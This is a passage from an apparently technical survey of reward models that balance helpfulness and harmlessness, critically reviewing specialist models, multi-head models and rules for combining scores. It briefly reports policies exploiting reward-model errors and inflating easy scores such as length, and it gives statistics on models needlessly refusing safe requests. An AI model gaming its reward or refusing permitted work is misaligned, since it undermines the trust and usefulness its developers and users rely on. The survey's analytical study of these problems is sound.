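Each $C$ is the set of test items that a model gets right. The denominator is the number of items that at least one specialist gets right, and the numerator is the number of those that the mixed model also gets right. Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks, which the paper interprets as limited transfer from the specialists to the mixed model.

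Retention can mislead because an item counts as known if either specialist was right about it. Suppose one specialist always prefers a refusal and the other always prefers an answer. Neither can tell a dangerous request from a safe one. But if every test item pairs a refusal with an answer, one of them is always right, so every item counts as known and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy.

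The real specialists come close to this. On the XSTest requests that deserve a refusal, retention was 0.864 and the mixed models' accuracy was 86.1%. On the dangerous requests described above, the figures were 0.426 and 41.6%. Averaged over all eight harmlessness tasks, they were 0.623 and 60.6%. Retention therefore adds little to plain accuracy. It also compares the mixed model with something no developer has, a pair of specialists and a perfect rule for choosing between them.

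Tanwar and Atanasova found that the harmlessness specialists scored 64% to 74% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks better, while the helpfulness specialists scored only 21% to 41%. They suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. But the same harmlessness specialists picked the better answer in only 18% of the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following. Another possible explanation is that they simply gave low scores to polished, eager answers. A reward model that did this would do well on the adversarial pairs and badly on the easy ones, without judging either kind of answer properly.

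Even when the mixed models picked the right answer, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists'. Tanwar and Atanasova treat this as a further drawback of mixing. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a small score difference means low confidence, and a model that is wrong more often ought to be less confident. The smaller scores might therefore reflect the lower accuracy rather than a separate problem.

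### Do the two goals compete for the same neurons?

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the models. For each specialist, they selected the tenth of neurons with the highest average activation on that specialist's own kind of data. Setting these neurons to zero in the harmlessness specialist lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same in the helpfulness specialist lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by seven points and raised its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about five. They conclude that the neurons that support one goal often suppress the other.

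A simpler explanation is that damaging a model moves its accuracy towards chance, whichever side of chance it started on. Removing the selected neurons lowered the harmlessness specialist's accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest requests that deserve a refusal, and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% on those that deserve an answer. Both figures moved towards 50%, as did accuracy on most tasks with two possible answers. Removing randomly chosen neurons did less damage, so the selected ones matter. But the gains on the opposite goal don't show that these neurons had been suppressing it.

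The researchers next compared the two specialists' lists of neurons. About half of all the neurons listed appeared on both, compared with 30% when they drew neurons at random in the same proportions from each layer. The overlap may overstate how much the two kinds of training have in common. Both specialists started from the same pre-trained model, so a neuron that was already highly active could make both lists whatever the training did, and the random draws don't account for this.

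Still, the shared neurons were important to the mixed model. Removing them lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons found on only one specialist's list never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. An overlap of half implies that the shared group was about twice as large as either of the other groups, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a big difference.

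Finally, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of these neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They recorded +1 if the two specialists' activations changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09. In the shared neurons, the specialists' activations therefore conflict clearly on harmlessness tasks and hardly at all on helpfulness tasks.

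Even the clear conflict doesn't explain the lost accuracy. A reward model that correctly prefers refusals for some requests and answers for others must have some neurons whose activity changes with the request. Copying activations into those neurons from a model that nearly always favours refusals would push the choice towards refusing, and copying them from a model that nearly always favours answers would push it towards answering. To show that sharing neurons lowers accuracy, someone would need to train mixed models that keep the two goals in separate neurons and see whether accuracy recovers.

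### One model with several outputs

A developer can also train one model that scores each quality separately. A reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and its final step computes the score as a weighted sum of them. A second set of weights, called a second head, can produce another score from the same numbers with almost no extra computation, because the heads share the rest of the model.

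Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a well-known model of this kind. Its 19 heads cover qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and code style. One head scores safety and learned from 30,000 examples marked safe or unsafe. None of the eight datasets used for training had ratings for every quality, so each head learned only from examples rated on the quality it scores.

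The heads learned to predict each answer's rating rather than which of two answers won. Ratings preserve how far apart the two answers are. If the developer records only the winner, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Predicted ratings also have a fixed scale, so a developer can set a threshold for an acceptable safety score, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores don't allow.

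To get a single reward, ArmoRM uses a small additional network called a gate. The gate takes only the prompt as input and gives each head a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x, y)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the weight of head $i$ for prompt $x$, and $r'_i$ is that head's score after a correction for length. Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity. They trained the gate on ten sets of preference pairs. In principle, the gate can give safety a large weight on a prompt about explosives and very little on a maths problem. This is similar to DeepSeek's sorting of prompts, but with continuous weights instead of two fixed categories.

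The researchers started from an existing single-score reward model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They left its layers unchanged and trained only the heads and the gate. The table compares the two models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

| RewardBench category | Single score | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
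| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Overall, including older test sets | 83.6 | 89.0 |

Because the layers did not change, the information behind these gains must already have been present in the single-score model, but its single score didn't reflect it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several heads, because the gate was trained on a great deal of extra preference data and the length correction may also have helped. Some of the gain in reasoning may come from familiarity, since one of the gate's training sets and the maths pairs in RewardBench both draw on an earlier project by Lightman and colleagues. A new single-score model trained on the additional data would have been the natural comparison, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't train one.

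*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, compares ArmoRM's layers with those of Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. In Skywork-Reward, the preference for one answer over another reached half its final strength about 90% of the way through the layers, whichever quality the pair of answers tested. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier on average, and the position varied much more between pairs. *reward-lens* attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multiple heads and its gate. However, the two models were also trained differently before ArmoRM gained its heads, which could account for part of the difference.

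### Ratings or pairs?

If a model has several heads, the developer must choose whether to collect ratings or comparisons for them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of label on the same answers. Annotators first rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one answer in each pair as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on each kind of label.

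| Training labels | RewardBench overall | Safety category |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Pairs, winner only | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Pairs, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted pairs | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well, as long as training used the strength of the preference. The weighted version multiplies the usual penalty by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Using both kinds of label worked best, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised the overall score further, to 94.1. The two kinds of label seem to contain slightly different information, because when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the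 time.

Five heads did no better than one, and the difference of 0.6 points is small enough to be chance. This isn't strong evidence against giving harmlessness its own head, because the dataset excluded unsafe content. Also, two of the four additional qualities, correctness and coherence, are largely parts of helpfulness, so ratings of them may add little.

The safety scores are surprising given this exclusion. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 94.6 in a category that mostly compares refusals with compliant answers to unsafe requests, while Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness specialists almost never preferred the refusal on RewardBench's dangerous requests. The most likely reason for the difference is the starting model. Tanwar and Atanasova's small models had only been trained to predict text. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a large model that had already been through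 post-training, and it scored 82.8 on safety as a prompted judge before any of this training. A large post-trained model may already have learned a lot about harm, so a single score can reflect that learning even when the new labels don't cover harm.

### When shared training helps

A 2025 experiment found that learning two tasks together can improve both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, gave one model a head trained on preference pairs and a set of heads trained on ratings of several qualities. The total penalty is the sum of the two usual ones, so both kinds of label shape the shared layers. They compared this joint model with models trained on only one kind of label. With Google's Gemma 2B as the base, 400,000 preference pairs and a large set of ratings by GPT models, the RewardBench scores were:

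| Output | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall score | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Average of the quality scores | 50.6 | 63.6 |

On the safety category, the overall score rose from 73.8 to 78.8 and the average of the quality scores rose from 46.1 to 61.5. With a tenth as many pairs and a smaller set of human ratings, the overall score rose more, from 66.2 to 81.1. The joint model learned from more data than either of the others, so some of the gain may come from the extra data alone.

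Zhang and colleagues also trained two separate models, one for the overall score and one for the individual qualities, and averaged their outputs. For prompts unlike the training data, they used the average to pick the best of up to 405 answers, then had a stronger reward model grade the choices. The averaged pair did worse than the single-score model alone because the model of individual qualities was weak and made the average less accurate. One model with both kinds of head did better than both the averaged pair and the single-score model. Separate models therefore don't guarantee better scores, especially when one of them has little good data.

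This seems to contradict Tanwar and Atanasova, whose models got worse when they learned two things at once. The likely difference is in how the goals relate. The qualities in these ratings, such as correctness and truthfulness, mostly rise and fall with overall preference. Zhang and colleagues rely on this in their theoretical argument, where they prove that

$$r_{\text{qualities}} \geq c \cdot r_{\text{overall}} - \varepsilon$$

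An answer with a high overall score is guaranteed a reasonable average score on the individual qualities. The constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on the data. The proof assumes that the two scores are positively correlated, which keeps $c$ from being negative. For helpfulness and harmlessness, this assumption is reasonable on everyday requests but fails on dangerous ones, where the fuller answer is often more harmful. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee on dangerous requests, where a developer most needs one.

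### Splitting safety itself

A developer can divide harmlessness further, with one head for each safety rule. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose ten rules on subjects such as privacy, discrimination and toxic language. They took about 70,000 pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model score each answer from 0 to 1 on every rule. They then measured how well each rule's scores predicted which answer people had preferred.

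Rules with more evenly spread scores predicted people's choices less well. The researchers measured spread by entropy, which is zero if every answer gets the same score and highest if all possible scores are equally common. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. They therefore gave each rule a weight of

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$ and $\tau$, normally 2, controls how strongly the formula penalises high entropy. Calculating the weights requires no further training.

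A longer version of the work, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), gives results on the 740 safety pairs in RewardBench. All four models below started from the same reward model, and the three with ten heads differ only in how they weight the rules.

| Reward model | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single score | 82.7% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten rules, weights from a gate like ArmoRM's | 86.0% |
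| Ten rules, weights from entropy | 88.5% |

With equal weights, the ten-rule model got about 21 more pairs right than the single-score model. The whole net gain came from safe requests that sound dangerous, where its accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 60.0% for the single-score model. It did slightly worse on requests that should be refused. Replacing equal weights with entropy weighting added about 22 more correct pairs, mostly from a single group of 136 requests that should be refused.

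The ten heads learned from ratings by a large language model, while the single-score model learned from preference pairs, so better labels could explain the gain just as well as the additional heads could. All ten heads measure safety, so the experiment also doesn't show how a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head would affect each other.

The reasoning behind the weights also doesn't hold in every case. Li and colleagues offer a proof that a high-entropy rule would receive almost no weight if a developer learned the weights from preference pairs. But the proof assumes that a high-entropy rule doesn't rate the better answer higher, which needn't be true of a rule whose scores are evenly spread. A perfect judge could use every score from 0.1 to 1.0 equally often and still rank every pair correctly. Conversely, a rule that gave every answer the same score would have zero entropy and receive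 the largest weight, although it could never identify the better answer. The researchers consider that case unlikely in practice.

This matters if a developer applies the same formula to helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the safety score is 0 or 1 equally often, and the helpfulness score takes each of ten values equally often. Their entropies are about 0.69 and 2.30, so the formula gives safety 69% of the weight and helpfulness 31%. Safety would count more than twice as much only because its scale has fewer steps.

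## How are the two scores turned into one ranking?

A developer who has a helpfulness score and a safety score for each answer still needs a rule for deciding which answer wins, and different rules can pick different winners from the same scores. Suppose a user is locked out of their own car and asks how to get in. The assistant can't check who owns the car, and the same instructions would help a thief. The judges score four possible answers from 0 to 1:

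| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B: safe partial help | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C: bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D: refusal with an explanation | 0.3 | 1.0 |

### The same scores under different rules

Six rules cover most of what developers do. Here $h$ is the helpfulness score and $s$ is the safety score.

- Weighted sum: $(1-w)h + ws$, where $w$ is the weight on safety.
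- Product: $h \times s$.
- Minimum: the lower of $h$ and $s$.
- Safety threshold: reject every answer with $s$ below a cutoff, then rank the rest by $h$.
- Safety first: rank by $s$, and use $h$ only to break ties.
- Judge chosen by type of prompt: rank by $s$ if the request is harmful, and by $h$ if it is harmless.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.5$ | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | B, then A and D tied, C |
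| Weighted sum, $w = 0.8$ | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | D, B, C, A |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.30 | B, A, D, C |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | B, A, D, C |
| Threshold of 0.5 | rejected | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | B, D, C, A |
| Safety first | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | D, C, B, A |
| By prompt, sorted as harmless | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | A, B, D, C |
| By prompt, sorted as harmful | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | C and D tied, B, A |

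Four answers make six preference pairs. Leaving aside the rule that depends on the type of prompt, B always beats A and D always beats C. The winners of the other four pairs depend on the rule:

| Pair | Equal weights | Safety weight 0.8 | Product or minimum | Threshold of 0.5 | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | A | C | A | C | C |
| A or D | tie | D | A | D | D |
| B or C | B | B | B | B | C |
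| B or D | B | D | B | B | D |

The product and the minimum both rank full instructions above either refusal. That ranking is reasonable if a safety score of 0.4 means that the instructions are easy to find and add little to what a thief already knows, but it is a mistake if 0.4 means that the answer breaks the developer's policy.

The order below first place matters because training uses it. When a policy is trained directly on pairs, a pair in which A beats D teaches it to give full instructions rather than an explained refusal. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If A, B, C and D were such a group, their average under the product rule would be 0.325. A scores 0.36, so training would make full instructions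 more likely. With a threshold of 0.5 and a reward of zero for rejected answers, the average would be 0.25, and training would favour B and D over A and C.

### What each rule assumes about the scales

Using a weighted sum assumes that helpfulness and safety are scored in comparable units. If helpfulness ran from 0 to 10 and safety still ran from 0 to 1, equal weights would put A first with 4.7, ahead of B with 3.45. However, adding a constant to all the helpfulness scores would not change the ranking.

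In the car example, A comes first when the weight on safety is below 0.375, B when it is between 0.375 and 0.75, and D when it is higher. But with a weighted sum, there may be no weight that puts a compromise first. If B, the partial help, were a little worse, with scores of 0.55 and 0.70, either A or D would beat it at every weight. The product and the minimum would both still put B first.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a very low score on the other. *FACES* (2026), a study of chatbots for emotional support, scored 1,829 answers to 369 prompts on five qualities and compared the top quarter under four ranking rules. Under the weighted sum, 11 answers in the top quarter (2.4%) met the study's criterion for a critical failure. None did under the minimum, the geometric mean (a root of the product) or a gated rule. The study compared rankings of existing answers,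 so the result doesn't show how much a trained policy would differ.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) warns that a model trained on a plain sum of scores will learn to increase the ones that are easiest to raise, such as those based on length, at the expense of factual consistency. It instead proposes a gate, under which good behaviour multiplies the reward only when the answer does well enough on the essential criteria.

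The product responds in the opposite way to changes of scale. Doubling every helpfulness score would not change the ranking, but adding a constant could. If helpfulness ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the products would be 0.76 for A, 1.44 for B, 1.10 for C and 1.30 for D, and both refusals would beat the full instructions. A product therefore needs a meaningful zero on each scale, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores don't have. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies the two scores, uses graded scores instead.

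Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a way to use a product with Bradley-Terry scores. For each quality, they subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability $p$ that the answer beats the reference, and the combined reward is

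$$u = \log p_{\text{help}} + \log p_{\text{harmless}} = \log (p_{\text{help}} \times p_{\text{harmless}})$$

If the verdicts on the two qualities are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the product of the two probabilities is the probability that the answer is good on both. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, about 4.4, but the products are 0.81 and 0.45, so multiplying the probabilities ranks the balanced answer clearly higher.

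Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, they tried weighted sums with nine different weights and reported the best. They counted an answer as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities, and the new reward produced more successes. That measure suits the new rule, since both require an answer to do well on each quality. The logarithm also shrinks the reward for raising an already high score, which makes errors in the reward model harder to exploit. But results improved even when the policy stayed close to the starting model, where such exploitation is rare, so the combination rule probably accounts for some of the improvement.

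The developer still has to decide how much each quality counts. Lowering the reference for one quality makes it easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other. A product can also be weighted with exponents. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which trains a system to steer a chatbot by adjusting its prompts, uses $q^6 s^4$, where $q$ is the quality of the response. Using helpfulness as $q$ in the car example gives the same ranking as the plain product, but B's reward is 2.25 times A's instead of 1.5. *SafeCtrl-RL* also gives zero reward to any response scoring below a threshold, for example 0.8, on critical measures such as toxicity.

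Taking the minimum works only if the two scales match exactly. A helpfulness score of 0.4 has to be as bad as a safety score of 0.4, or the rule will cap the reward in the wrong place. Raising the higher score also doesn't change the reward, so an answer with 0.4 for both qualities would tie with A, even though A is far more helpful.

A threshold only requires a meaningful cutoff on the safety scale and helpfulness scores that rank the answers correctly. But small errors near the cutoff have large effects. If the safety judge gave A 0.5 instead of 0.4, A would move from last place to first, whereas under the product rule it would stay second.

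A threshold can also leave training with nothing to learn from. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out that GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. If each answer is safe with probability $p$ and the group has $G$ answers, the chance that the group contains both safe and unsafe answers is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

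If the model answers a prompt safely only 5% of the time, a group of eight answers will include both safe and unsafe ones about a third of the time. Nearly all the other groups will be entirely unsafe. If every rejected answer gets zero, those groups provide no training signal, even though these are the prompts where the model most needs to improve. In preliminary runs on harmful prompts, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. A developer could avoid this problem by varying the reward for rejected answers according to how unsafe they are.

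### When safety always comes first

Ranking by safety first needs no common units, since each score is only compared with other scores of the same kind. But helpfulness counts only when two safety scores are exactly equal. If the judge gave D a safety score of 0.99 instead of 1.0, the bare refusal would beat the explained one. Ties are rare when scores are finely graded, so helpfulness would hardly matter. The rule works better when the safety judge uses a few broad levels.

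A weighted sum can have the same effect. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a safety score of either 0 or 1, with a weight large enough for safety to dominate the other terms. It adds a smaller reward for helpfulness, between 0 and 1, and subtracts a penalty for refusing a harmless request. If the safety weight exceeds the largest possible total of the other terms, no unsafe answer can score higher than a safe one.

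In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) had the model being trained score its own answers, then built preference pairs in which the safer answer won and helpfulness broke ties. They dropped pairs in which the two answers' scores were too similar overall. After training on these pairs, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 9.90 out of 10 for harmlessness and 7.14 for helpfulness on a set of safety-related questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers also trained four models with weighted mixes of the two goals. The most harmless of these also scored 9.90 for harmlessness, but only 6.17 for helpfulness.

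Much of the gain may come from the improved answers rather than the safety-first rule. For each prompt, the model also wrote an improved answer, and Huang and colleagues kept the prompt only if this answer scored higher than all the original ones on both qualities. Any sensible rule would rank the improved answer above the original ones, so the safety-first rule could only affect pairs of original answers.

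Their training penalty also weakens the safety-first rule where it matters most, when one answer is safer and the other is more helpful. It gives each pair a weight that grows with the difference between the two answers' total scores, which count both qualities equally. In the car example, safety first would label D the winner over A, but both total 1.3, so the pair would have zero weight and the policy would learn nothing from it.

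### Choosing the judge by the type of prompt

Meta used both the type of prompt and a threshold when it trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It had tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt has a tag or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the question about the car had no tag, all four answers would be above the 0.15 threshold, so they would be ranked by helpfulness alone and A would come first. With a tag, they would be ranked by safety alone and A would come last.

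On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe answers scored above it. On a prompt without a tag, such an answer would get its full helpfulness score.

The switch also means that one answer's safety score can be compared with another's helpfulness score. Suppose a prompt has no tag, and an unsafe answer to it has a safety score of 0.14 while a bare refusal has a helpfulness score of 0.10. The switch uses those two scores, so the unsafe answer ranks higher. Meta rescaled the rewards before training, but that didn't change their order. A developer could prevent such rankings by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every answer below the safety threshold.

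Chen and colleagues proposed a more recent version in October 2026. Their reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{on harmful prompts} \\ \min\left(s, \dfrac{s + h + o}{3}\right) & \text{on harmless prompts} \end{cases}$$

where $o$ is a score for honesty. The three scores come from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads. Taking the minimum on harmless prompts is meant to stop a very safe but useless answer from getting a high reward.

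This rule gives refusals a much higher reward than a plain minimum of helpfulness and safety would. Suppose the question about the car counts as harmless and every answer has an honesty score of 0.9. B then gets 0.80, D 0.73, C 0.67 and A 0.40. Under the plain minimum, C, a refusal, would get only 0.1. When an answer's safety score is above its average score, the reward is the average, and a refusal's high safety and honesty scores raise that average. The reward falls below the average only for answers like A, whose safety score is below their average.

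The researchers tested the prompt-dependent reward by removing it from their full method, which has three other parts. They trained Qwen3-8B and measured how often it refused the safe requests in XSTest. It refused 1.2% of them with the full method and 7.8% without the reward. Removing only another part, a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts, raised refusals to 6.6%, and removing both raised them to 14.4%. The experiment doesn't compare the minimum with a plain average on harmless prompts, so the benefit may come entirely from treating the two kinds of prompt differently.

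### Fitting the weights to ranked examples

Choosing a weight by hand is hard because its effect depends on the scales of both scores. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead specified how example answers should rank, then calculated weights that would produce those rankings.

The researchers started with a written policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each kind of request, the policy set one of three ideal responses. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more sympathetic and is used, for example, when a user talks about self-harm. The model should comply with all other requests, including safe ones about sensitive subjects.

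Mu and colleagues broke the policy down into yes-or-no statements about an answer, which they call propositions, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, or provides at least part of what the user requested. A grader model judges each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a score. They had observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions than when they apply a whole policy at once. They used 518 answers they had labelled themselves to write the grader's instructions. On these answers, the largest grader they tested was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

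The grader's probabilities also determine how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes, ranging from ideal to disallowed. Depending on the type of response that the policy calls for, an answer gets between 18 and 23 scores in total. The reward adds a weighted sum of these to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

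Here $\phi_i$ is one of the scores and $w_i$ is its weight.

To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content. The policy determines how the four should rank. For every pair of a better and a worse answer, the penalty is

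$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better}))$$

If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the penalty is 0.4. It falls to zero once the better answer is at least one point ahead.

The helpfulness score is part of the total, so the fit takes its scale into account, and nobody has to work out how many points of safety equal a point of helpfulness. Suppose the helpfulness model scores the disallowed answer three points above the perfect refusal. The penalty then disappears only if the rules give the refusal at least four points more than the disallowed answer. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

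The researchers compared three policies of a size comparable to GPT-4, all trained on the same helpfulness data. One had no safety data, one was also trained on human safety labels, and one used the rules. The first two columns of results come from human evaluators, and the last covers real user requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Flagged requests answered without unsafe content |
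|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules eliminated most unsafe answers with hardly any increase in refusals. Human labels produced a safer model, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. The rule-trained model gave unsafe answers to about 4% of the flagged requests, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. The grader's propositions were also used to measure these rates, which could favour the rules, but Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, ranked the three models in the same order.

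Mu and colleagues summarise the human evaluation with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The model trained with rules scores 97.1, the one without safety training 95.8 and the one trained on human labels 91.7. But this way of combining the columns treats a percentage point of unsafe answers as no worse than a percentage point of needless refusals. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse might choose the model trained on human labels.

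The first version of the baseline trained on human labels refused every safe request in the test, because its data contained too few low-ranked refusals. The researchers added more before making the comparison above. With the rules, a needless refusal directly gets a low reward during training, so it matters less if a dataset lacks such examples.

They also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for a disallowed one. These weights generally led to more refusals than the fitted ones. Multiplying them by ten, however, made the model about as safe as human labels did, with far fewer needless refusals. Fitting the weights therefore doesn't determine how much safety should count. The penalty requires the same one-point lead whether the worse answer is a clumsy refusal or contains dangerous instructions. A developer could require a larger lead over dangerous answers,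 but would then have to choose its size.

### Turning two labels into one ordering

A developer training directly on preference pairs can apply a rule to the labels before training, without calculating a combined reward. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a simple rule of this kind as a baseline. The helpfulness label decides the winner if both answers are safe, and the harmlessness label decides otherwise. If the cutoff for a safe answer is 0.5, the four answers about the car rank B, D, C, A, as they do under the threshold rule.

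Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, or BFPO, also specify how strongly the policy should favour the winner. Each pair has a helpfulness label, and each answer has a safety label $S$ of 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The target for the pair is

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2} S_{\text{more helpful}} - \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{less helpful}} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
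|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | +1.0 |
| safe | safe | +0.5 |
| unsafe | unsafe | −0.5 |
| unsafe | safe | −1.0 |

A positive target means training should make the more helpful answer relatively more likely, and a negative one means the opposite. The penalty is the squared difference between the policy's actual shift and the target, after scaling the target by a constant. It is therefore the same whether the shift overshoots the scaled target or falls short of it by the same amount.

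For the car, BFPO gives the same order as the threshold rule. The difference appears when both answers are unsafe. BFPO then ranks the less helpful one higher, on the grounds that detailed harmful instructions are worse than vague ones. Zhang and colleagues also prove that without the final ½, training on these targets has the same solution as reinforcement learning with the reward

$$(P_{\text{safe}} + c)(P_{\text{help}} + \tfrac{1}{2})$$

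where $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that people would call the answer safe, $P_{\text{help}}$ is the probability that they would find it more helpful than another of the model's answers, and $c$ is the average safety of answers to the prompt. This is a product rule with added constants, which stop a zero on one quality from cancelling the other.

They trained Mistral 7B on 30,000 pairs about helpfulness and 30,000 about safety. The table compares BFPO with methods that mix the two sets of labels. The helpfulness score comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last column shows the share of harmless responses to prompts that invite harmful content.

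| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs only, DPO | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| Safety pairs only, DPO | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| Both sets mixed, DPO | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| Both sets mixed, IPO | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |
| BFPO, no final ½ or balanced batches | 15.6 | 88.8% |

DPO (direct preference optimization) is Rafailov and colleagues' method, and IPO is a variant with a squared penalty like BFPO's. Most of the improvement over mixed DPO also appears with IPO, so it probably comes from the penalty rather than the new ordering. Full BFPO is 5.5 points more harmless than IPO and about equally helpful, but it also draws equal numbers of helpfulness and safety pairs in each training batch. Without this balanced sampling and the final ½, BFPO is slightly less harmless than IPO and 2.4 points more helpful. The ordering seems to improve the trade-off, but by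 much less than the comparison with DPO suggests.

BFPO also worked as an extra stage for a model that had already been through preference training. With about 1,500 harmful prompts, it raised the share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO reached 74.4%. The same classifier labelled the training answers and graded the final ones, so some of this gain may reflect the classifier's standards.

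Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use the same kinds of label but change only the pairs. They begin with the more helpful answer as the winner and then apply three rules:

1. If the winner is safe, keep the pair.
2. If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, swap them.
3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

In the car example, A starts as the winner of three pairs and loses all three after the swap. The other three pairs stay as they are, which again gives B, D, C, A. Ordinary DPO can then train on the result. Kim and colleagues also add an optional margin $\Delta$ to the penalty for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer:

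$$-\log \sigma(d - \Delta)$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two answers' DPO scores, and $\sigma$ is the function the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn a difference into a probability. With a larger margin, the safe answer has to lead by more to reach the same penalty.

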